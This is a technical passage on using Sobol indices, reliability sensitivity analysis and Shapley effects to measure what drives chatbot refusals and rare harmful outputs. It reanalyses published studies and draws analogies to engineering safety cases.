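The earlier figure of 0.286 for the effect of prompt type on the criterion is a partial eta-squared. The effect accounts for only about 2% of the total variance.

The difference lies in the denominator. In an analysis of variance, each factor has a sum of squares, which measures how much of the variation it accounts for. The residual has one too, for the variation left over. Partial eta-squared is

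factor's sum of squares ÷ (factor's sum of squares + residual sum of squares)

The denominator of a Sobol index also includes the other factors.

The published F statistics are enough to convert one into the other. A factor with k values has k − 1 degrees of freedom, and its F statistic is its sum of squares per degree of freedom, divided by the same quantity for the residual. Multiplying F by the factor's degrees of freedom therefore gives its sum of squares, in units where the residual's sum of squares equals its own degrees of freedom. For the criterion, this gives:

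| | Degrees of freedom | F | F × degrees of freedom | Share of total variance | Share of variance within models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | 395.0 | 4,740 | 90.9% | |
| Type of system prompt | 7 | 16.61 | 116 | 2.2% | 25% |
| Clarity | 2 | 33.67 | 67 | 1.3% | 14% |
| Residual | 290 | | 290 | 5.6% | 61% |

Dividing 116 by 116 + 290 reproduces the 0.286. Dividing 116 by the total of 5,214 gives 2.2%, which is the first-order Sobol index of prompt type when all 13 models, eight prompt types and three clarity levels have equal weight. For discriminability, the same calculation gives 90.6% for the model, 0.7% for prompt type, 0.1% for clarity and 8.5% for the residual.

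For a company choosing among the 13 models, the share of total variance is the more useful figure, because switching models would usually change the readiness to refuse far more than rewriting the system prompt. A company that has already chosen its model can't change the 91%, so the last column is more relevant. In that column, the type of prompt accounts for a quarter of the variation on average.

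The reported averages imply that the criterion has a standard deviation of about 0.49 between models, 0.08 between types of prompt and 0.06 between levels of clarity. The residual has a standard deviation of about 0.12, which is larger than either effect of the system prompt.

### What the residual contains

The paper's appendix confirms that the analysis fitted only main effects. The experiment has 13 × 8 × 3 = 312 cells, and the 290 residual degrees of freedom are exactly those of the interactions:

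| Interaction | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|
| Model and type | 84 |
| Model and clarity | 24 |
| Type and clarity | 14 |
| All three | 168 |

The residual therefore contains both every interaction and the noise in the scores, so the published figures only set limits on the total index of prompt type. The index is at least 2.2% if none of the residual involves prompt type and at most 7.8% if all of it does. Within models, the limits are 25% and 86%, a range too wide for a developer to tell whether the type of system prompt is one influence among several or nearly the only one.

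Robustness checks in the appendix suggest that some of the residual is noise. The same conversion gives the following shares of the variance within models:

| | All 13 models, all available requests | Ten open-weight models, 850 requests | All 13 models, same 28 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system prompt | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| Clarity | 14% | 18% | 8% |
| Residual | 61% | 52% | 72% |

The residual is largest where each cell is based on only 28 requests, eight of them unsafe. It still makes up half the variance within the ten open-weight models, where each cell summarises 2,550 responses. Interactions, including quirks of particular wordings, probably account for much of that half.

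Another analysis in the paper did test an interaction, using the frequencies of the six kinds of response. The effect of clarity on the kind of response depended on the type of prompt. The chi-square statistic for this interaction was about twice the statistic for clarity and about a ninth of the statistic for prompt type. These ratios are a rough guide to the relative sizes of the effects. Statistical significance is less informative here, because almost any difference is significant with 2.4 million responses.

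A full decomposition would need no new queries, because the design is balanced and the residual splits exactly into the four interactions above. Analysing the three wordings of each prompt separately, instead of pooling them, would increase the number of values from 312 to 936 and leave 624 degrees of freedom for measuring how much the wording matters. A separate table for each model would be even more useful to someone who deploys only one of them.

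Both scores average over the requests, so decomposing them cannot show how the effect of each system prompt varies from one request to another. That would require treating the request as a factor too.

### Personas and tasks

*No for Some, Yes for Others* comes closest to publishing Sobol indices of refusal. Its team includes the sensitivity analysts Emanuele Borgonovo and Elmar Plischke. The team gave 16 open-weight models three harmless tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness, and rating offensiveness. Each prompt asked how a particular person would answer, using one of 15 personas, such as "a Black person" or "a woman", and one of nine wordings. Testing every combination on every text would have taken too many queries, so the team drew personas and wordings at random for each text.

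Their index compares the distribution of outcomes for each value of a factor with the overall distribution. If p is the overall refusal rate and p_x the rate when the factor has value x, the two indices for a yes-or-no outcome are

their index = average of |p_x − p| ÷ 2p(1 − p)

first-order Sobol index = average of (p_x − p)² ÷ p(1 − p)

Their index ranked the model first, then the task, the persona and the wording. The index uses absolute differences, so the values for different factors are not shares of a total. The analysis covered factors only one at a time.

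The paper's refusal rates for each model and task are enough for an ordinary variance split, with equal weight for every model and every task:

| Source of variation in single refusals | All 16 models | Without the two Llama 2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27.1% | 4.8% |
| Task | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Interaction of model and task | 13.9% | 4.7% |
| Persona, wording, text and their interactions | 54.4% | 88.5% |

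With all 16 models, the interaction is three times as large as the main effect of the task. It arises mainly because the two Llama 2 models refused to rate offensiveness 77% and 87% of the time, while most of the others rarely refused anything. Leaving out those two old models cuts the share due to the choice of model from 27% to 5%. The 91% in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment would also change with a different set of models.

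The persona's main effect is small. Average refusal rates ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person, which can account for at most about 4% of the variance. But personas had a large effect in some models. Qwen1.5-32B, for example, never refused to rate offensiveness without a persona in the prompt, but refused 17% of the time with one. A tester who dropped personas because their average effect is small would miss such effects.

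These were all refusals of harmless tasks. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) also tested harmful requests, with system prompts that assigned a role or personality. In Llama-3.2-3B, assigning a trait changed the refusal rate by 6.4 percentage points on average, but it changed the decision on 12.4% of individual requests. Some of these changes cancelled out in the overall rate, because on average about 9.4% of decisions changed in the trait's main direction and 3.0% in the opposite one. Comparing only overall refusal rates would miss about half of the changed decisions.

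Cao's flip rate is close to the quantity in Jansen's formula for a total index, since the squared difference between two yes-or-no decisions is 1 when they differ. If the decisions under two randomly chosen traits differed on 12.4% of requests, the trait's total index would be half that rate divided by the variance of the decisions, or about 30%. Cao instead compared each trait with no trait, so the true index could be higher or lower.

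### The same request in other words

Most safety tests send each request in a single form. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured how much the form matters for accuracy on standard benchmarks. They introduced typos, extra spaces, added quotation marks and paraphrases that left the correct answer unchanged. They then split the variance of right and wrong answers into two parts:

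total variance = variance of each question's average score + average variance within a question

The second part's share of the total is the total index of the prompt's form, including sampling noise. This share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat these figures as upper bounds on the effect of form.

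Shares this large must come mainly from interactions between form and question, together with noise. For example, a typo may make the model fail one question, while an extra space makes it fail another. Differences in how hard the forms are overall explain much less. If half the forms gave an accuracy of 80% and the other half 70%, that gap would account for only 1.3% of the variance. If refusals behave the same way, a tester has to send every request in several forms, because adding a fixed margin to the measured rate of harm can't correct for wording.

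Changes to a prompt's form also compound. Romanou and colleagues found that combining two such changes reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one benchmark by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone, and that the order of the changes mattered.

Studies disagree somewhat about whether larger models solve the problem. Qin and colleagues, who measured interactions among the words of a prompt in 50 open models, found that larger models were less sensitive to small changes. Romanou and colleagues found similar shares of variance in large and small open-weight models. Both findings can be true because a model that makes fewer mistakes has less variance overall, and the form of the prompt can account for the same share of that smaller total. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) analyzed the scores that models give to possible next words and found that the template around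 a question typically had more influence than the question itself.

### Sixteen languages

The most detailed variance split for prompt language comes from a study of political neutrality, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), in which 11 models wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages. Each model argued for and against a position and wrote neutral passages, and the score measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides.

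Language alone accounted for 1.0% of the variance, and its interaction with topic for 6.4%. No language had an effect in the same direction on every topic, so averaging over topics would have made language seem hardly to matter. Together, the terms involving language made up 62% of the variation between combinations of model, language and topic, compared with 12% for those involving the choice of model. For refusal, by contrast, the choice of model dominated. A safety test in English alone could miss such an effect, and a multilingual test should report results for each topic in each language.

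The other 88% of the variance lay between passages with the same model, language and topic. It barely changed when Amayuelas and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so it was mostly due to the prompts rather than random word choice. The ten neutral prompts for each combination differed in genre, aspect of the topic and connecting phrase, such as "about" or "regarding". But these three features explained only 6% of the variation among the passages. Most of it came from particular combinations of words, or from one model's reaction to them, so a table of Sobol indices for named features would not explain it.

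One run of such an experiment gives reliable averages across models but unreliable results for individual models. Amayuelas and colleagues split the ten passages for each combination into two halves and compared the scores. The scores for each language and topic correlated at 0.87 between the halves when averaged over models, but at only 0.40 for individual models.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) found a similar problem when 12 models answered survey questions about values. For each model and question, the paper added the standard deviation across random seeds to the standard deviation across 30 wordings of the system prompt. In 49 of 117 cases, the sum exceeded the standard deviation between models. This is a stricter test than comparing variances. If the seed and wording standard deviations were each 60% of the standard deviation between models,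 they would add up to 120% of it, but their variances would add up to only 72% of the variance between models.

They left out three further cases because the models refused. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, did not answer questions about homosexuality or abortion under any wording. Leaving out refusals is reasonable in a study of opinions, but in a safety test it would remove the behaviour under study.

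### The same prompt sent twice

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times on each of four open-weight models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The decision (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) varied between runs for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature zero, the decision still varied for 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because of small numerical differences in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

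These percentages overstate how often a single test is wrong. If a model gave an unusual answer to a prompt 5% of the time, there would be a 64% chance of at least one such answer in 20 runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single response matched the most common decision 92.5% of the time across all temperatures, 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest temperature. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

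The instability was concentrated in certain topics. Among requests to reproduce copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. A crossed experiment with the same number of responses for every topic would therefore produce much noisier scores for copyright than for self-harm. Collecting more responses where the responses vary more would make sense.

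The judge's prompt is another source of variation. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) graded responses from six models using 12 versions of the judge's prompt. For DeepSeek V3, the reported rate of harm ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rewordings that kept the same structure and framing. The judge's prompt should therefore be a factor in the experiment, especially if a regulator will compare the resulting rate with a threshold.

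### The missing study

No published study appears to have computed Sobol indices of harmful output for a deployed frontier model. Existing studies cover small open-weight models, measure something other than harm, or report effects that are not shares of variance. For example, *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) tested refusals by ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a balanced crossed design. It analysed them using logistic regressions with main effects and a test of the interaction, which do not give each factor's share of the variance.

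Gupta and Tanwisuth have already collected some of the data such a study would need. On October 8, 2026, they sent each of 50 requests to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 72 different system prompts and once with none, for a total of 3,650 cases per model. Treating the request, the type of system prompt and its clarity as factors would give first estimates of the Sobol indices for refusal in each model.

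Only some of the 50 requests are unsafe, which is too few to estimate what drives harmful compliance. The models also received each combination of request and system prompt only once, so the analysis couldn't separate the interaction between the request and the exact wording from sampling noise. A dedicated experiment could use 200 unsafe requests, the same 72 system prompts and two responses to each combination, with a judge that sees both the request and the response. That would take 28,800 responses per model, or about 14 million tokens at 500 tokens each.

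## What changes when unsafe outputs are rare or measured on another scale?

Well-guarded chatbots seldom give harmful answers. When failures are this rare, much of the variance in a Sobol analysis can come from interactions between inputs, and an analyst needs far more queries to estimate it. The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the safety score, so the same chatbot can show a clear interaction in its failure probabilities and none in their log-odds.

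### Failures that need two conditions

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer exactly when two independent conditions hold, such as a fictional framing (A = 1) and a rare language (B = 1). Each holds with probability p. The safety score is then AB, with mean p² and variance p²(1 − p²).

If A holds, the chatbot fails with probability p, because only B is still needed. If A does not hold, it never fails. The variance of these two averages is p² × p(1 − p), and dividing by the total variance gives

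first-order index of A = p³(1 − p) ÷ p²(1 − p²) = p ÷ (1 + p)

B has the same index. Subtracting both from 1 leaves

interaction share = (1 − p) ÷ (1 + p)

| Probability of each condition | Failure rate | Each first-order index | Interaction | Each total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 82% | 91% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 98% | 99% |

In the last row, learning that the request is fictional raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, but a tester still can't tell which fictional requests will fail, so the variance hardly falls.

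For the medication assistant, by contrast, the interaction accounted for only 16% of the variance when each feature occurred in 1% of requests. This is because each feature also raised the risk on its own, and the variance from these separate effects shrinks more slowly than the interaction's as the features become rarer. Suppose two conditions each occur in 1% of requests and always cause a failure together. The interaction accounts for 92% of the variance if each condition alone causes a failure 1% of the time, but only 21% if each does so 10% of the time. A tester therefore has to measure the small failure rates under single conditions before assuming that a rare failure is mostly due to interaction.

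With k conditions that must all hold, the component for any group of j conditions has variance p^(2k − j) × (1 − p)^j. Adding up all the groups of that size and dividing by the total variance gives

share from groups of j = C(k, j) × (1 − p)^j × p^(k − j) ÷ (1 − p^k)

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j conditions out of k. This share equals the probability that exactly j conditions are absent, given that at least one is. When each condition is rare, most of them are usually absent, so most of the variance belongs to the largest groups. For p = 10%:

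| Conditions needed | Failure rate | Main effects | Pairs | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 18% | 82% | none |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.8% | 99% |

An analysis that stopped at pairs would explain less than 1% of the variance of a five-condition failure.

### A good fit that misses the failures

Ferrere and colleagues often captured most of a model's variance with components that each involve one or two inputs. Those components can still miss a severe failure, because the failure may contribute far less to the variance than ordinary changes in the score do.

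Take a harm score from 0 to 1 that follows the formula

f = 0.02 + 0.10C + 0.88AB

Feature C, which might be a request for blunt language, is present in half of all requests, while A and B are each present in 1%. The variance due to C is 0.0025, and the whole AB term adds 0.00008, so main effects explain 97% of the variance. But for a request with all three features, a model built from those main effects predicts a harm score of 0.14, when the true score is 1.

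Adding up the indices, as recommended earlier, shows a shortfall of 3%. That shortfall could come from many trivial errors or from one disastrous response. Looking at the largest individual errors would show which if the sample contained the disastrous response, but a random sample of 1,000 requests probably doesn't.

### Indices for the failure event

Engineers who study the reliability of structures meet this problem often, and one solution is to change the score. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, illustrate it with a river behind a dyke. An ordinary analysis asks which inputs influence the water level, while a target analysis asks which inputs influence whether a flood occurs. The target Sobol index replaces the score with 1 if the failure occurs and 0 if it does not:

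target first-order index of X = variance of P(failure | X) ÷ P(1 − P)

P is the overall failure probability. In the harm-score example, if any score above 0.5 counts as a failure, C's index falls from 97% to zero, and the index for the interaction of A and B rises from 3% to 98%.

However, the threshold itself creates interactions. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2018) tested a weighted sum of independent, normally distributed inputs, which has no interactions. It counted a failure whenever the sum passed a limit, which happened about 1.4% of the time.

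| Weight of the input | Share of the sum's variance | Target first-order index | Target total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 68% | 26% | 94% |
| 4 | 30% | 5% | 73% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Interactions account for about 69% of the variance of the failure event. One extreme input value is seldom enough to pass the limit, so whether it leads to failure depends on the other inputs. The share due to interactions grows as the limit rises. For a sum of three equally important inputs, main effects account for 65% of the event's variance when half of all cases pass the limit, but only 17% when one case in a hundred does, according to formulas given by Il Idrissi and colleagues. A large interaction in a rare event is therefore weak evidence that a model treats a combination of features specially.

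### A flood over a dyke

Lemaître and colleagues also analysed a simplified model of a river beside an industrial site. Four inputs varied at random: the flow rate, the friction coefficient of the river bed, and the heights of the bed upstream and downstream. The water rose above the dyke in about 86 of 100,000 random cases, a probability of 0.00086.

Estimating the target indices took 600,000 model runs, repeated 50 times to check the results. The friction coefficient alone accounted for 24% of the variance of the flood event, and its total index was close to 1. The flow rate alone accounted for only 1% but also had a large total index.

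The event and the water level can also have different leading causes. In a version of the river model with correlated inputs, Il Idrissi and colleagues report that the flow rate and the downstream height matter most for the water level. For floods, friction came second, just behind the flow rate. (The flood ranking uses Shapley effects.)

Sobol indices don't show whether raising an input makes failure more or less likely, so Lemaître and colleagues propose shifting the distribution of one input and recalculating the failure probability by reweighting the existing runs. In the river model, a higher average flow or a lower average friction coefficient made floods much more likely. Lemaître and colleagues consider this method more useful to an engineer than a ranking of inputs.

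The calculation is short for an independent on-off feature. If the feature is present in a fraction a of all requests and a fraction q of failures, changing its frequency to a′ multiplies the failure rate by

q × a′ ÷ a + (1 − q) × (1 − a′) ÷ (1 − a)

For the chatbot that fails only when both conditions hold, A is present in every failure, so q is 1 and doubling the frequency of A doubles the number of failures. When p is 10%, A's first-order index is only 9%, which does not reflect this effect.

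*Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities* (2021) computes Sobol indices for the failure probability itself, using the parameters of the input distributions as the features. These indices show which uncertain assumption about the inputs most affects the estimated failure rate.

### Differences among failures

A tester may want to know why some failures are worse than others. Raguet and Marrel (2018) call the study of this question conditional sensitivity analysis in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, because it considers only cases in which the failure has occurred. They warn that its results can differ widely from those of a target analysis.

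The harm-score example is an extreme case. Every failure has both A and B, so neither feature can explain differences in score among failures. C does not affect whether a failure occurs, but it raises a failure's score from 0.90 to 1.00, so it explains all the variation among failures. A developer should therefore work on A and B to make failures less frequent, and on C to make them less severe.

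Analyzing only the failures also makes independent inputs dependent. If either of two independent conditions is enough for a failure, and each holds half the time, the conditions have a correlation of −0.5 among the failures, because a failure without one must have the other. The ordinary variance split no longer holds among the failures, so the analyst needs the methods for correlated inputs.

### Finding enough failures

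*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that plain random sampling needs about 10^(r + 2) samples to estimate a failure probability of 10^(−r) to within 10%. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests, a tester would need about a million queries to estimate the probability alone, before estimating any indices.

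Importance sampling, which oversamples risky inputs and reweights the results, reduces the number of queries needed. Suppose the two-condition chatbot meets each condition in 1% of requests. A tester who gives each condition a 50% chance sees a failure in 25% of queries. In real use, the two conditions occur together in 0.01% of requests, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01/25, or 0.0004. About 300 queries then give the same 10% accuracy as a million without importance sampling. Unless the indices are computed with the same weights, they describe the test distribution, in which A, B and their interaction each account for a third of the variance.

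This only works if the tester already suspects A and B. Subset simulation, which requires less prior knowledge, runs a batch of random inputs, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, makes small random changes to those inputs to produce a new batch, and repeats. Four rounds can reach failures with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to failure, so early batches can't guide the search if a chatbot is perfectly safe until both A and B hold.

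Faster searches can also give wrong estimates. In the river model, Lemaître and colleagues tried a standard method that looks for the single most likely failure point and approximates the failure region around it. With only 52 runs, it estimated a flood probability of 0.058%, which is the right order of magnitude. But on a test function with six separate failure regions, it estimated 54% when the true probability was about 0.6%. Jailbreaks that work in unrelated ways could also form separate failure regions.

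Once a tester has a collection of failures, no further queries are necessary. Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, build on earlier work that applied Bayes' rule to the problem. The rule converts the distribution of an input among failures into the probability of failure for each value of that input. For an on-off feature, it leads to

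target first-order index = P ÷ (1 − P) × (q − a)² ÷ (a(1 − a))

where a and q are again the feature's frequency among all requests and among failures. A hundred failures are enough to estimate q with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The failures must be a fair sample, though. Complaints from users are not, since people notice and report some kinds of harm more than others.

Ehre and colleagues used importance sampling to find failures of a test function with three inputs and a failure probability of about 0.5%. They estimated the first-order indices with relative errors of 2% to 3% from 40,000 runs, while a pick-freeze method had errors of 9% to 38% after 2.5 million runs. Total indices were harder to estimate because they depend on the joint distribution of all the other inputs among the failures. The estimates were already noticeably less accurate in an example with four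 inputs.

The model runs used to estimate a failure probability can also be used to estimate sensitivity measures. Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022), in *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, reuse importance-sampling runs this way to calculate Shapley effects for the failure event. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) does the same for a target and a conditional measure together. Monteiro and colleagues extended the approach to 30 inputs. However, in a forest-fire model with ten inputs and 5,400 failures, their three estimates agreed with one another but did not match the reference values.

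### Safety cases for automated driving

Carmakers already use sensitivity analysis to argue that a system containing machine learning is safe. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the process behind the approval of a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The process ends in a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

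The designers deliberately make failures depend on several conditions. In one example, the car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Werling and colleagues add one to each count for caution and assume that the sensors fail independently, which gives a probability of 0.000011 that at least two miss the same pedestrian. Supporting the same figure by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure.

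A chatbot with a separate output filter has a similar design, because a harmful answer reaches the user only if both the chatbot and the filter fail. Assuming that these failures are independent is harder to defend than it is for the camera, radar and laser scanner, because a single disguised request may get past both a chatbot and a filter trained on similar text.

For each dangerous scenario, the BMW process simulates many random cases, estimates the risk of injury and uses sensitivity analysis to trace the risk to its sources. In a worked example with simplified figures, another vehicle partly blocks the lane. Simulating 100,000 cases gave an estimated probability of 0.000056 (± 0.000011) for an injury in the upper two of three severity levels. Such scenarios occur about once in 50 hours of driving, so the risk was roughly ten times the limit for the whole system.

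Plots of the simulated cases showed that the car's own speed dominated the risk and that more precise control would barely help. Lowering the maximum speed would have made the system much less useful. The engineers found an acceptable remedy using data from the fleet, which showed that vehicles were cutting in from congested lanes. They limited how much faster the car could drive than the traffic beside it.

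Werling and colleagues recommend variance-based indices when there are too many inputs to plot. They also insist on weighting every sensitivity by the risk of its scenario, because a 10% reduction in the most dangerous scenario can matter more than a 90% reduction in a harmless one.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

The odds of a failure are its probability divided by the probability of no failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a chatbot's log-odds of harmful compliance are −4 + 2A + 2B. On this scale, each feature always adds 2, so there is no interaction. Converting the log-odds into probabilities changes the picture:

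| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| A present | 0.119 | 0.500 |

A now adds 10 percentage points without B and 38 points with it. If A and B are independent and each is present half the time, each main effect has a variance of 0.0145 and the interaction has a variance of 0.0049. The interaction therefore accounts for about 14% of the total variance, compared with zero for the same chatbot in log-odds.

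This situation should be common, because language models compute a score for each possible next word and convert the scores into probabilities with a similar curve. A model that adds up evidence to compute its scores will still show interactions in its probabilities.

An interaction can also appear in log-odds when there is none in the probabilities. If the four probabilities are 2%, 12%, 12% and 22%, each feature adds 10 points whether or not the other is present. In log-odds, the interaction accounts for 9% of the variance and has a negative sign, as if the features partly cancelled each other. Two analysts could report opposite conclusions about the same chatbot if one analysed failure rates and the other used logistic regression, which works in log-odds.

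Some interactions remain on every scale that preserves the order of the risks. In the earlier example of pounds and kilograms, choosing pounds raises the risk under one hospital setting and lowers it under the other, and no such change of scale can make the effect consistent. For a yes-or-no score, rescaling leaves every Sobol index the same, because any change to a score with only two values amounts to shifting and stretching it. The rare two-condition failure therefore keeps its 98% interaction whichever two different numbers the analyst uses for failure and success.

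### Which scale for which question

Probabilities suit a developer who wants to reduce the number of harmful answers, because a rise of one percentage point means the same number of extra failures whatever the starting probability. If a regulator sets a limit on the harm score, the natural output to analyze is whether the score exceeds that limit.

Log-odds are better for studying how a model combines features, especially at low risks, where large proportional changes are only small changes in probability. But they can give great weight to differences that never matter in practice. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million is as large in log-odds as a rise from one in a thousand to one in two, so a feature could dominate the analysis even if the risk stays negligible whatever its value.

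Log-odds are also hard to estimate from yes-or-no answers. If a prompt produces no failures, its estimated log-odds are minus infinity. A common fix adds half a failure and half a success to the counts, but the result then depends on the number of answers sampled. With no failures, the estimate is −3.0 after 10 answers and −7.6 after 1,000. When the interface doesn't return exact probabilities, analysing failure rates is safer. Publishing the rates also lets readers check other scales.

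### When one severe failure matters most

Replacing the harm score with a severity-weighted score seems a natural way to make severe failures count more. Suppose half of all requests lead to a minor harm that scores 1, and a rare combination of inputs, found in one request in 10,000, adds much more to the score.

| Cost of the rare failure | Its share of the expected cost | Its share of the variance |
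|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 100 | 2% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 99.8% |

Because variance squares the costs, it first understates how much the rare failure matters to anyone who considers it intolerable, and then exaggerates its contribution to the average cost. The ranking of the features depends almost entirely on the cost the analyst assigned to the rare failure. It also depends on chance, because in a sample with no such failure, the minor harm would account for all of the variance, even in the last row.

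Another option is to study a high quantile of the score, such as the level that only 1% of responses exceed. Raguet and Marrel have doubts about this approach because sensitivity indices for quantiles are hard to estimate and, in their view, harder to interpret than indices for whether a defined event occurs.

Werling and colleagues estimate a separate probability for each of the three levels of injury instead of combining them into a single cost. A chatbot developer could likewise define a few classes of harm, from rude answers to usable instructions for a weapon, and report the failure probability and the target indices for each class. For the worst class, even one occurrence may be unacceptable, so the most urgent question is whether any input can produce it. Sobol indices can't answer this because they are averages over an input distribution, so the developer has to search deliberately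 for the worst input.

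## What do Sobol indices show and miss compared with other explanations?

A developer who can query a chatbot can also explain its outputs with SHAP or counterfactual explanations. SHAP, one of the most popular methods, gives every feature a share of a single output. It is closely related to functional ANOVA and mainly differs in dividing interaction effects among the features. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to a prompt that would prevent a failure.

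### Dividing a joint result

SHAP applies a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its players. If the players join the team one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the amount by which the team's earnings rise when that player joins, averaged over all possible joining orders.

To explain one output of the medication assistant, we can treat the request's two features as the players. A request for a child in unfamiliar units has a risk of 80%. Suppose again that each feature is independently present in half of all requests. The average risk is then 26%. It is 45% if we know only that the patient is a child, and 46% if we know only that the units are unfamiliar.

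| Order | Child patient adds | Unfamiliar units add |
|---|---|---|
| Patient first | 19 points | 35 points |
| Units first | 34 points | 20 points |
| Average | 26.5 points | 27.5 points |

The two averages add up to 54 points, which is the difference between this request's risk and the mean. With d features, the general formula is

Shapley value of i = Σ |T|! × (d − |T| − 1)! ÷ d! × [v(T and i) − v(T)]

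where the sum covers every group T that lacks i, and v(T) is the result for that group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of T come before i.

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) lists four properties that a division of a total among players should have. The shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If the players take part in two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in each. Shapley proved that only his formula has all four properties.

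### SHAP as redistributed ANOVA

The figures for the medication assistant are its SHAP values for that request. They also follow directly from the functional ANOVA components, which were 19 points for the patient, 20 for the units and 15 for the interaction. Giving each feature half of the interaction produces 26.5 and 27.5. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, set out this connection for any number of features. If the features are independent,

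SHAP value of i = Σ f_S ÷ |S|, summed over all groups S that contain i

A main effect goes entirely to its own feature, a pair's interaction is split in two, and a three-way interaction is split in three.

In practice, SHAP software removes a feature by replacing its value with one from a comparison case. The choice of comparison can change the explanation completely:

| Comparison request | Child patient | Unfamiliar units |
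|---|---|---|
| Adult, familiar units | 38 points | 40 points |
| Child, familiar units | 0 points | 70 points |
| Adult, unfamiliar units | 68 points | 0 points |
| Child, unfamiliar units | 0 points | 0 points |
| Average of all four | 26.5 points | 27.5 points |

Herren and colleagues show that using several comparison cases amounts to averaging the results for each case. The link to functional ANOVA holds only if the averages are taken over a distribution in which the features are independent, though the real features need not be.

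The number of groups doubles with every added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes a common shortcut, which is to query the model on a sample of groups and estimate the values by weighted regression. Herren and colleagues point out that machine-learning models often have hundreds of features but run quickly, whereas engineering simulations have few inputs and run slowly. Chatbots are difficult in both respects, because a prompt can have hundreds of words and each response takes time and money.

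### Dividing the variance

Shapley's rule can also divide the variance of the output among the features. Owen proposed this in 2014, defining v(T) as the variance that the features in T explain. The resulting shares are called Shapley effects. When the inputs are independent, a feature's Shapley effect is the variance of its main effect plus a share of the variance of each interaction it belongs to, split equally among the features in that interaction.

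| | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child patient | 37% | 48% | 59% |
| Units | 41% | 52% | 63% |
| Sum | 77% | 100% | 123% |

When the inputs are independent, a feature's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices. The first-order index leaves out the feature's interactions, the total index counts them in full, and the Shapley effect splits each one equally among the features involved. Every interaction involves at least two features, so the Shapley effect is never above the midpoint of the two indices. If all the interactions are between pairs, as here, it is exactly at the midpoint.

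The main advantage of Shapley effects over Sobol indices is that their shares of the output variance always add up to 1. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) notes that first-order and total indices lack this property, which can make it hard to judge whether one input matters more than another. One input may have the larger first-order index and another the larger total index, whereas Shapley effects give a single ranking.

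Shapley effects also still sum to 1 when inputs are correlated and the ordinary variance decomposition no longer holds. For X₁ + X₂ with a correlation of 0.8, the first-order indices are 0.9 each and the total indices are 0.1 each. The Shapley effects are 0.5 each, and Iooss and Prieur show that this is true whatever the correlation.

The other example, f = X₁, is harder to interpret. Learning X₂ before X₁ explains 64% of the variance because the two are correlated, but learning it after X₁ explains nothing more. X₂ therefore gets the average, 32%, even though the model never uses it, and X₁ gets the remaining 68%.

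Owen and Prieur defend this kind of sharing with the extreme case in which each of two inputs determines the other. The output is then equally a function of either one, so equal credit is reasonable. Shapley effects also exist when some combinations of inputs are impossible. In an example about the weight of sea turtles, the two features are being male and carrying eggs, which never occur together.

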